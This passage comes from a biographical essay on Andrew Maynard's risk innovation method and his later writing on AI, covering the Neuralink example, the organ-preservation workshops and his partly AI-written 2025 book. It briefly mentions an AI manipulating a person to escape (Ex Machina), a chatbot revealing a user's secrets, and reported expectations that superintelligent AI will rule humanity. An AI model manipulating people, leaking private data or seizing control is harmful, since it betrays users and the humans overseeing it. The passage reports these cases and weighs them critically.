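3. Work out how those threats could become obstacles for the enterprise.
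4. Decide what to do next.

In 2019 Maynard and Scragg applied the same method to Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Neuralink had just described a system with thousands of channels for exchanging signals with the brain. Doctors might use it to treat conditions such as epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and Musk had also spoken of enhancing healthy people. Maynard and Scragg limited themselves to three areas of value for each group, to avoid what they called "paralysis by overanalysis":

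| Group | What it might value |
|---|---|
| Neuralink | Transformative medical treatment; cheap, widely available enhancement; technological leadership |
| Investors | Products that deliver on their promise; a trustworthy brand; a high return |
| Customers | Reliable, high-performance products; acceptable health risk; security, privacy and autonomy |
| Communities | Social equity; fair work practices; stability and security |

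These entries are the two authors' guesses. Neuralink did not take part, and neither did any patients.

Ethics, health, and governance and regulation stood out when Maynard and Scragg matched the values with orphan risks. The largest concentration was under organisations and systems. They concluded that some of the greatest threats to the technology came from how companies and regulators operated rather than from the implant itself.

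The customers' interest in autonomy shows how the later steps work. The manufacturer might still own the implant after surgery, or the patient might have to pay a subscription to keep it running. Maynard and Scragg singled out both arrangements as sources of difficult questions about privacy, security and autonomy. A patient who stopped paying could lose a device that controls seizures. If one such case were widely reported, it might put off other patients and lead regulators to intervene, which would threaten the investors' return.

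For the final step, the article recommends clear principles for ethical conduct, attention to regulation and standards, work to build trust, and enough flexibility to cope with surprises. It also advises companies to repeat the exercise as conditions change. A company would have to make this general advice specific, for example by guaranteeing maintenance for the life of the implant and settling who controls the data before it recruits its first patient.

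### What the approach adds to existing methods

The idea that risk goes beyond health and money was already familiar in business. Many large companies practise enterprise risk management, keeping a single list of everything that might stop them from meeting their objectives. The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which is broad enough to include a loss of trust. Maynard's contribution was more practical: a list of commonly neglected risks, a separate place for what outsiders value, and a worksheet short enough for a founder with no risk department.

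Maynard now describes the relationship between risk innovation and existing risk tools more mildly. In 2015 he stressed how outdated those tools were. In *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application* (2024), Maynard, Oye and colleagues wrote that risk innovation had been meant from the start to complement established methods, including enterprise risk management and ISO 31000. The later position is easier to defend, because a company making nanotubes still needs to measure its air.

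Risk innovation is closer to responsible innovation, the practice of developing a technology with its social effects and the people affected in mind. Maynard and Scragg shared that aim but complained that many such approaches were hard to put into practice, especially in a fast-moving industry. A start-up is more likely to spend two hours on a worksheet than to organise a year of public meetings.

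The Planner saves time, but a founder can complete it alone and guess what the people affected want, whereas responsible innovation usually involves asking them. The Planner also has a different purpose, which is to help an enterprise succeed, so harm to outsiders becomes pressing when they can retaliate. A community with little money or political influence may have a lot to lose and no way to obstruct the company. Maynard's comparison with a market has the same weakness, because people may be willing to protect something without being able to.

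Maynard and Scragg accepted that their method "can thus be seen to favor the enterprise". They answered that a company that takes a wider view of risk can align its success with ethical conduct. That is often true, but it offers little guidance when the unethical choice is the profitable one.

### Can anyone set priorities without measuring?

In a 2018 talk, Maynard called risk innovation "more a mindset than a methodology", according to a summary by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. He does not claim that his maps measure anything, and he and Scragg described their Neuralink map as subjective and qualitative, a starting point for further thought.

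People can sensibly rank things they have not measured, and a founder may have good reason to worry more about privacy than geopolitics. But the number of entries on a map is an unreliable guide to importance. Maynard and Scragg suggested that clusters of risks could show a company where to focus its resources, yet the size of a cluster depends partly on how the list is divided. Standards and regulation, for example, are separate entries that overlap considerably, and merging them would shrink the group that looked most threatening to Neuralink. A count also doesn't reflect how likely or severe each risk is.

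The same problem affects the most substantial trial of the approach. In the 2024 study, Maynard and colleagues held three workshops with partners of ATP-Bio, a US research centre that develops ways to preserve organs, tissues and other living material for longer. Such advances could disrupt existing arrangements, such as the system for allocating donated organs, which assumes that a heart remains usable for only a short time.

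The workshops dealt with food, human health and biodiversity. Sixteen of the 18 invited organisations took part, sending 17 people in all. Each workshop lasted 90 minutes. Participants had 15 minutes to list what companies, investors, customers and communities might value, with 73 suggestions to draw on, and another 15 to match these with the orphan risks. The researchers then counted how often people had chosen each risk and converted the counts to a scale from 1 to 10.

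Five risks scored at least 5 in all three workshops: ethics, perception, black swan events, governance and regulation, and reputation and trust. Participants were less concerned about privacy in biodiversity than in the other two fields, and more concerned that others would misuse the technology. In the health workshop ten risks scored above 5, compared with three in the food workshop.

These scores rank risks only within each workshop. The most frequently chosen risk always received a 10, however many people chose it, so a 7 in one workshop may not reflect the same level of concern as a 7 in another. Each workshop had only four to eight people, so one or two of them could change the order. The partners included companies, public agencies and museums, but they were answering for customers and communities who were not in the room.

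Maynard and colleagues called the approach "highly effective in providing insights", but said they had not designed the study to prove that it improves outcomes. They recommended longer workshops and follow-up research. All five authors had either helped to develop risk innovation or held a role in ATP-Bio. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether an ordinary discussion of the same length would have produced similar ideas.

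Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of risk innovation. A useful one would follow start-ups that used the Planner and similar ones that did not, and record which problems each group foresaw, what they changed, and what later went wrong. Until then, the case for the method rests on its low cost and the plausible idea that people notice more with a good checklist.

### Service on an industry-funded board

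Maynard was a trustee of the North American branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) from 2012 to 2021, alongside his university posts. ILSI is a non-profit organisation that supports research on food and health and gets much of its money from industry. His CV lists him as vice-chair from 2019. In 2021 the branch became the Institute for the Advancement of Food and Nutrition Sciences. He co-chaired its board until 2023 and left in 2024.

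Critics have long questioned whether ILSI is independent of the companies that fund it. In 2019 Sarah Steele and colleagues published an analysis of the institute's dealings in the journal *Globalization and Health*, using emails they had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They argued that governments should treat ILSI as an industry group, not a neutral scientific body. Steele's co-author Gary Ruskin led US Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry. ILSI rejected the charge and denied protecting industry from unfavourable policies or laws.

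The dispute was about the whole institute, and sitting on the board of one branch is not evidence of misconduct. Maynard had favoured joint funding by government and industry since his time in Washington, as long as an independent body chose and reviewed the research.

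## How did his work turn to AI, and where does it stand now?

Maynard came to AI gradually, as one of many technologies that he thought society was badly prepared for. In 2018 he published *Films from the Future*, a book that uses science fiction films to discuss how people should develop new technologies. *A Philosophy of Being Human*, an online overview of his work, recommends the book's eighth chapter, "AI and the Art of Manipulation", to readers interested in AI. The chapter discusses *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a humanoid robot wins a young programmer's trust and uses him to escape from its maker. Maynard returned to persuasion in 2024, after OpenAI's research indicated that a new voice mode for ChatGPT was not dangerously persuasive. He thought this finding was less certain than it seemed.

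*Future Rising*, a personal exploration of people's relationship with the future, followed in 2020. It covers much more than AI. Maynard argued that people can imagine a different future and work towards it, but he was unsure whether they have the will. His later writing on AI similarly argues that people can still choose how they live with the technology.

He also studied AI as a field of research. His Arizona State University profile, *Andrew Maynard*, lists a paper that he, his doctoral student J. Wang and four colleagues submitted in 2022. They concluded that AI research was more like "normal science" than "revolutionary science". In the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's terms, normal science solves problems within an accepted framework, while revolutionary science replaces the framework.

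In the same year Maynard founded the Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State. It describes itself as a community interested in what it might mean to be human "in a technologically transformed future", and how that question should affect what people do now. A weekly newsletter of the same name began in 2023 and had more than 4,700 subscribers by mid-2026. In October 2024 Maynard and Sean Leahy, now the initiative's executive director, launched a podcast, *Modem Futura*. Maynard also sat on the university's AI advisory committee and its ethics committee on AI technology in 2024 and 2025, though membership alone is not evidence of how much he influenced the university's rules.

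Much of his writing in these years describes his own experiments with AI. He asked ChatGPT to develop a college class about itself and wrote about the result for *Slate*. He also tested whether it could write a passable novel, a possibility he would have ruled out a week earlier.

### Technology transitions

Maynard is a professor of advanced technology transitions and now works at Arizona State's Thunderbird School of Global Management. The term refers to how a society goes through the changes brought by a powerful new technology. According to his university profile, the idea concerns how societies move "from disruption to flourishing". Thunderbird describes the move as "from disruption to dignity".

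Asking whether one product is safe is a narrower task. An assessor can test whether a homework chatbot gives children dangerous advice or leaks their personal details. Even if it passed every test, schools would still have to decide what to teach, how to mark essays and what a teacher's expertise is for. Adding up the results for individual products would not answer these questions, because they arise from widespread use.

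Maynard and the venture capitalist Jeffrey Abbott tell a story of this kind in *AI and the Art of Being Human* (2025). The education ministry orders teachers at a fictional Singapore school to use AI in every subject by the next term. Some of the staff panic, although no software has failed. One still writes all her lesson plans with a fountain pen, and a colleague has to persuade her that AI can add to her skill without replacing it.

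Maynard has published two short guides to thinking about such transitions. One uses an analogy, and the other compares threats and opportunities. He has also proposed a university school for the subject. But he still writes about particular uses of AI. The Future of Being Human initiative lists essays from 2025 on the risks of using AI to write emails and on chatbots that remember conversations. Such chatbots could reveal a user's secrets to someone else.

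The broad approach makes success harder to judge. A regulator can say that a chatbot has failed a test, but it is much harder to say when a society has finished a transition or whether it went well. "Flourishing" and "dignity" are reasonable aims, but they don't determine whose interests should come first when those interests conflict.

It can also blur responsibility. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues for concentrating on who is accountable for AI rather than on abstract debates about the very distant future or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper is not about Maynard, whose examples are mostly about the near future, but talk of a whole society adapting can likewise draw attention away from the companies that caused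 the disruption and profit from it.

In an interview for ASU News' *Lessons on maintaining your humanity in the world of AI technology* (2025), Abbott said that people who cause unintended harm when building AI should accept their share of responsibility and help to reduce the damage, much as polluters can offset their pollution. Without legal duties, his proposal depends on the builders' goodwill.

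Another objection is that people often exaggerate the importance of their own time. In *On Being Undisciplinary*, Maynard (2026) counts today's transitions among the most profound in history, though he accepts that every generation probably claims to be on the cusp of a new era and that people often coped with past upheavals better than expected. This is consistent with his 2022 finding, since a field can progress by ordinary steps and still have extraordinary effects.

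### How much of the 2025 book did AI write?

AI wrote the first draft of *AI and the Art of Being Human*, which came out in October 2025. Asked what part AI had played, Maynard replied, "Rather a lot!" ASU News describes the book as "written by AI with the help of" Abbott and Maynard.

In a footnote, the two men describe how they worked:

1. They spent several months using OpenAI's ChatGPT to record their ideas and aims and to map out a possible structure.
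2. They prepared detailed plans for each chapter and a "shared compass", a statement of where they wanted the book to go.
3. They used Anthropic's Claude to draft the text in a combination of their two voices.

Maynard told ASU News that the stories and the tools they help develop are "all the products of AI", although he and Abbott had supplied the starting ideas and refined the results. Neither account gives a percentage for the AI's share, which would depend on how much of the draft survived their revisions and whether a heavily edited sentence still counts as the AI's.

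They worked this way because they thought readers needed the book urgently and because they wanted to use the methods they were recommending. They say they checked their facts and sources, and they take responsibility for any errors.

The origin of the tools is less clear. The book presents them as drawn from the authors' experience with start-ups, students and policymakers, whereas Maynard credited AI with producing them in an interview. Both accounts can be true if the authors provided the ideas and AI turned them into tools. But a reader cannot tell which of the 21 tools came from years of practice and which began as a plausible suggestion from a chatbot.

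### AI as a mirror

The book's main idea is that AI acts as a mirror. Developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing, so it can imitate how people speak, reason, sympathise and solve problems. Abbott and Maynard think seeing these abilities in a machine makes people ask what is distinctive about themselves. The mirror can distort, because some groups are much better represented in the training data than others.

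They recommend four attitudes, which they call postures. Curiosity means exploring what AI makes possible before rejecting it. Intentionality means choosing deliberately instead of accepting the software's suggestions by default. Clarity means looking past both hype and fear, and care means continuing to look after the people and systems that one's choices affect.

One of the tools, the Mirror Test, is for moments when AI seems to know someone too well. It has three questions:

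- What did I just see?
- What does this reflection assume about me?
- What could the AI not reflect?

In a fictional example, an art student named Wei Lin draws a hesitant self-portrait, and an AI program turns it into a confident one. In answer to the first question, he says the new picture is skilful and looks like him but feels like someone else. In answer to the third, he says the program cannot reproduce the feeling of being fifteen and unsure who he is becoming. He then makes another portrait that draws on both versions. Teachers can use the exercise to discuss what a student wants from a piece of work beyond technical polish.

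The book's opening story is less convincing. Elena, who runs a start-up in Munich, types half a sentence into an AI model. It replies with her company's secret performance measure, a revenue target from her private notes and figures from a spreadsheet she has never uploaded. Abbott and Maynard explain this as pattern-matching against millions of similar documents. Pattern-matching could account for the style of the reply, but hardly for several unpublished details at once. A leak would explain them far better. Abbott and Maynard do caution that the model's reconstruction of her childhood memory is fictional and may be beyond current AI.

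They chose fiction because they thought real experience of AI was still too new and poorly documented to guide people. Stories can help readers imagine a problem, but they can't show that a tool works, because the writers choose the ending. In Elena's story, for example, investors praise her pitch as the most human they have heard all year.

Abbott and Maynard cite a book by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on AI as a mirror. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that calling AI "superhuman" implicitly erases what is most important about being human. A similar objection could be made to Maynard's claim that AI can replicate what people think of as defining them. An AI model can produce a sympathetic message without feeling sympathy, so it has copied only the outward expression of sympathy.

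Maynard accepts much of this. He told ASU News that AI is neither aware nor human, but "does an amazing job of feeling human". He and Abbott also call the search for an essential quality that AI can never touch "a losing game". That view fits poorly with another of their tools, the Human Qualities Spectrum. According to *AI and the Art of Being Human*, the Future of Being Human initiative's web page about the book, the tool separates what AI replicates from "what remains uniquely yours".

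### His positions on AI risk and governance

Maynard's clearest warning is about loss of agency, which was once just one of his 18 orphan risks and is now central to his work. He told ASU News in December 2025 that AI agents, which complete tasks without step-by-step instructions, could make work more efficient, from managing email to setting an organisation's strategy. But he sees a risk that people will give away their own agency, "especially if we do it without thinking about the consequences".

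However, delegation does not always reduce agency. A manager with a good assistant often has more control over their day, and an AI agent that handles routine messages could have the same effect. Maynard's qualification about thoughtlessness allows for this. The danger is greater when someone can no longer check the work or take it back.

Some people who build AI expect a far larger loss of control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who thought superintelligent AI would end up ruling humanity permanently. The person did not prefer this outcome but saw no way to stop it, and considered it much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who criticizes such resignation, found that many people in San Francisco see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities.

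The four postures do little to answer that argument. Abbott and Maynard place human agency in the pause before a person responds to what AI has produced. Pausing may help someone decide whether to accept a suggestion, but it would not help a population whose governments and companies had already handed their decisions to machines. Preventing that would require laws and institutions.

Maynard also opposes removing safeguards to speed up development. His essay "AI and the lure of permissionless innovation" asks what could go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI and other advanced technologies. Permissionless innovation is the principle that developers should be free to try new things without prior approval, and that governments should step in if harm appears.

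There is a serious case for it. Regulators cannot foresee every use of a new technology, so demanding proof of safety may block benefits nobody has discovered yet. Delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment. Maynard's own 2016 complaint about outdated rules partly supports this case.

His nanotechnology work may explain why he still wants safeguards. He pressed for instruments and toxicity tests early because clear evidence of harm may come only after people are ill. How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can take a faulty chatbot off its website within hours, but it has no way to recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

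He is much more permissive about students. In *AI in Higher Education*, an essay in the Future of Being Human initiative's *Rethinking Higher Education in the Age of AI*, he argues that students need "playgrounds, not playpens". He thinks AI is changing so fast that universities restrict curiosity and hands-on experiment "at our peril". This is consistent with wanting guardrails for developers, because a student's failed experiment usually affects few other people.

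The usual objection is that students who get their essays from a chatbot may skip working out an argument, which is the main benefit of writing an essay. Letting students experiment does not solve this unless teachers can see how they used the AI. Maynard has explored one possible answer, having ChatGPT analyse students' long conversations with AI for signs of what they learned. Teachers could then judge the process as well as the finished essay, although someone would have to check ChatGPT's analysis.

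Maynard was also curious about AI's role in his own profession. In 2025 he spent four days testing whether Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes long reports, could produce a doctoral dissertation. Soon after getting access to the tool, he began to wonder when scholarship without AI would seem outdated. The experiment appears in the Future of Being Human initiative's *The Art of Doing Nothing*, alongside an essay on the "artisanal intellectual" and the value of human intellectual work when AI can do much of it.

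### Thunderbird, a sabbatical and "undisciplinary" work

By August 2026, after about eleven years at the School for the Future of Innovation in Society, Maynard had moved to the Thunderbird School of Global Management. Leahy moved with him, and the Future of Being Human initiative became affiliated with Thunderbird that month. The initiative's *Future of Being Human moves to the Thunderbird School of Global Management* sets out plans for new approaches to global leadership in an age of AI but gives no reason for the move.

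Several of Maynard's other roles also ended in 2026, according to his CV. He had served since 2012 on the World Economic Forum committee that chooses its annual list of ten emerging technologies, and since 2017 on an advisory panel for *Nature Nanotechnology*.

He is now on sabbatical. On 22 November 2026 he announced that he was pausing the newsletter until 25 April 2027 because he needed to be more disciplined with his time. On that date he will reveal a project he has "pre-registered". Researchers pre-register a study by recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to change them quietly later. Maynard published his plan in encrypted form and will release the key in April. He said he did this so that he could not just give up on the project.

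The announcement included *On Being Undisciplinary*, his account of what connects his work, which he admits can look like a disconnected jumble. His academic papers cover subjects from pig farms to AI risk, the topic of an August 2026 paper. He has also made a browser game about guiding a fragile bubble through an increasingly complicated future, websites meant for both machines and people, and a paper that he describes as written, "not co-written", by an AI model.

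Maynard writes that someone judging his work by conventional academic standards might reasonably consider him "a mediocre academic and shallow scholar", and he is fairly sure many of his colleagues suspect this. But he says a coherent set of ideas has guided his work, and that he has tested, doubted and refined them for almost three decades. He groups what matters to him under six headings, beginning with a changing world, and questions whether academic norms still suit that world.

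His citation record is good evidence against the charge of mediocrity, at least for his earlier career. By June 2022, his papers had 21,888 citations on Google Scholar. The ten most cited appeared between 2003 and 2008, and all concern nanomaterials or other very small particles. His work on AI is too recent to judge by citations.
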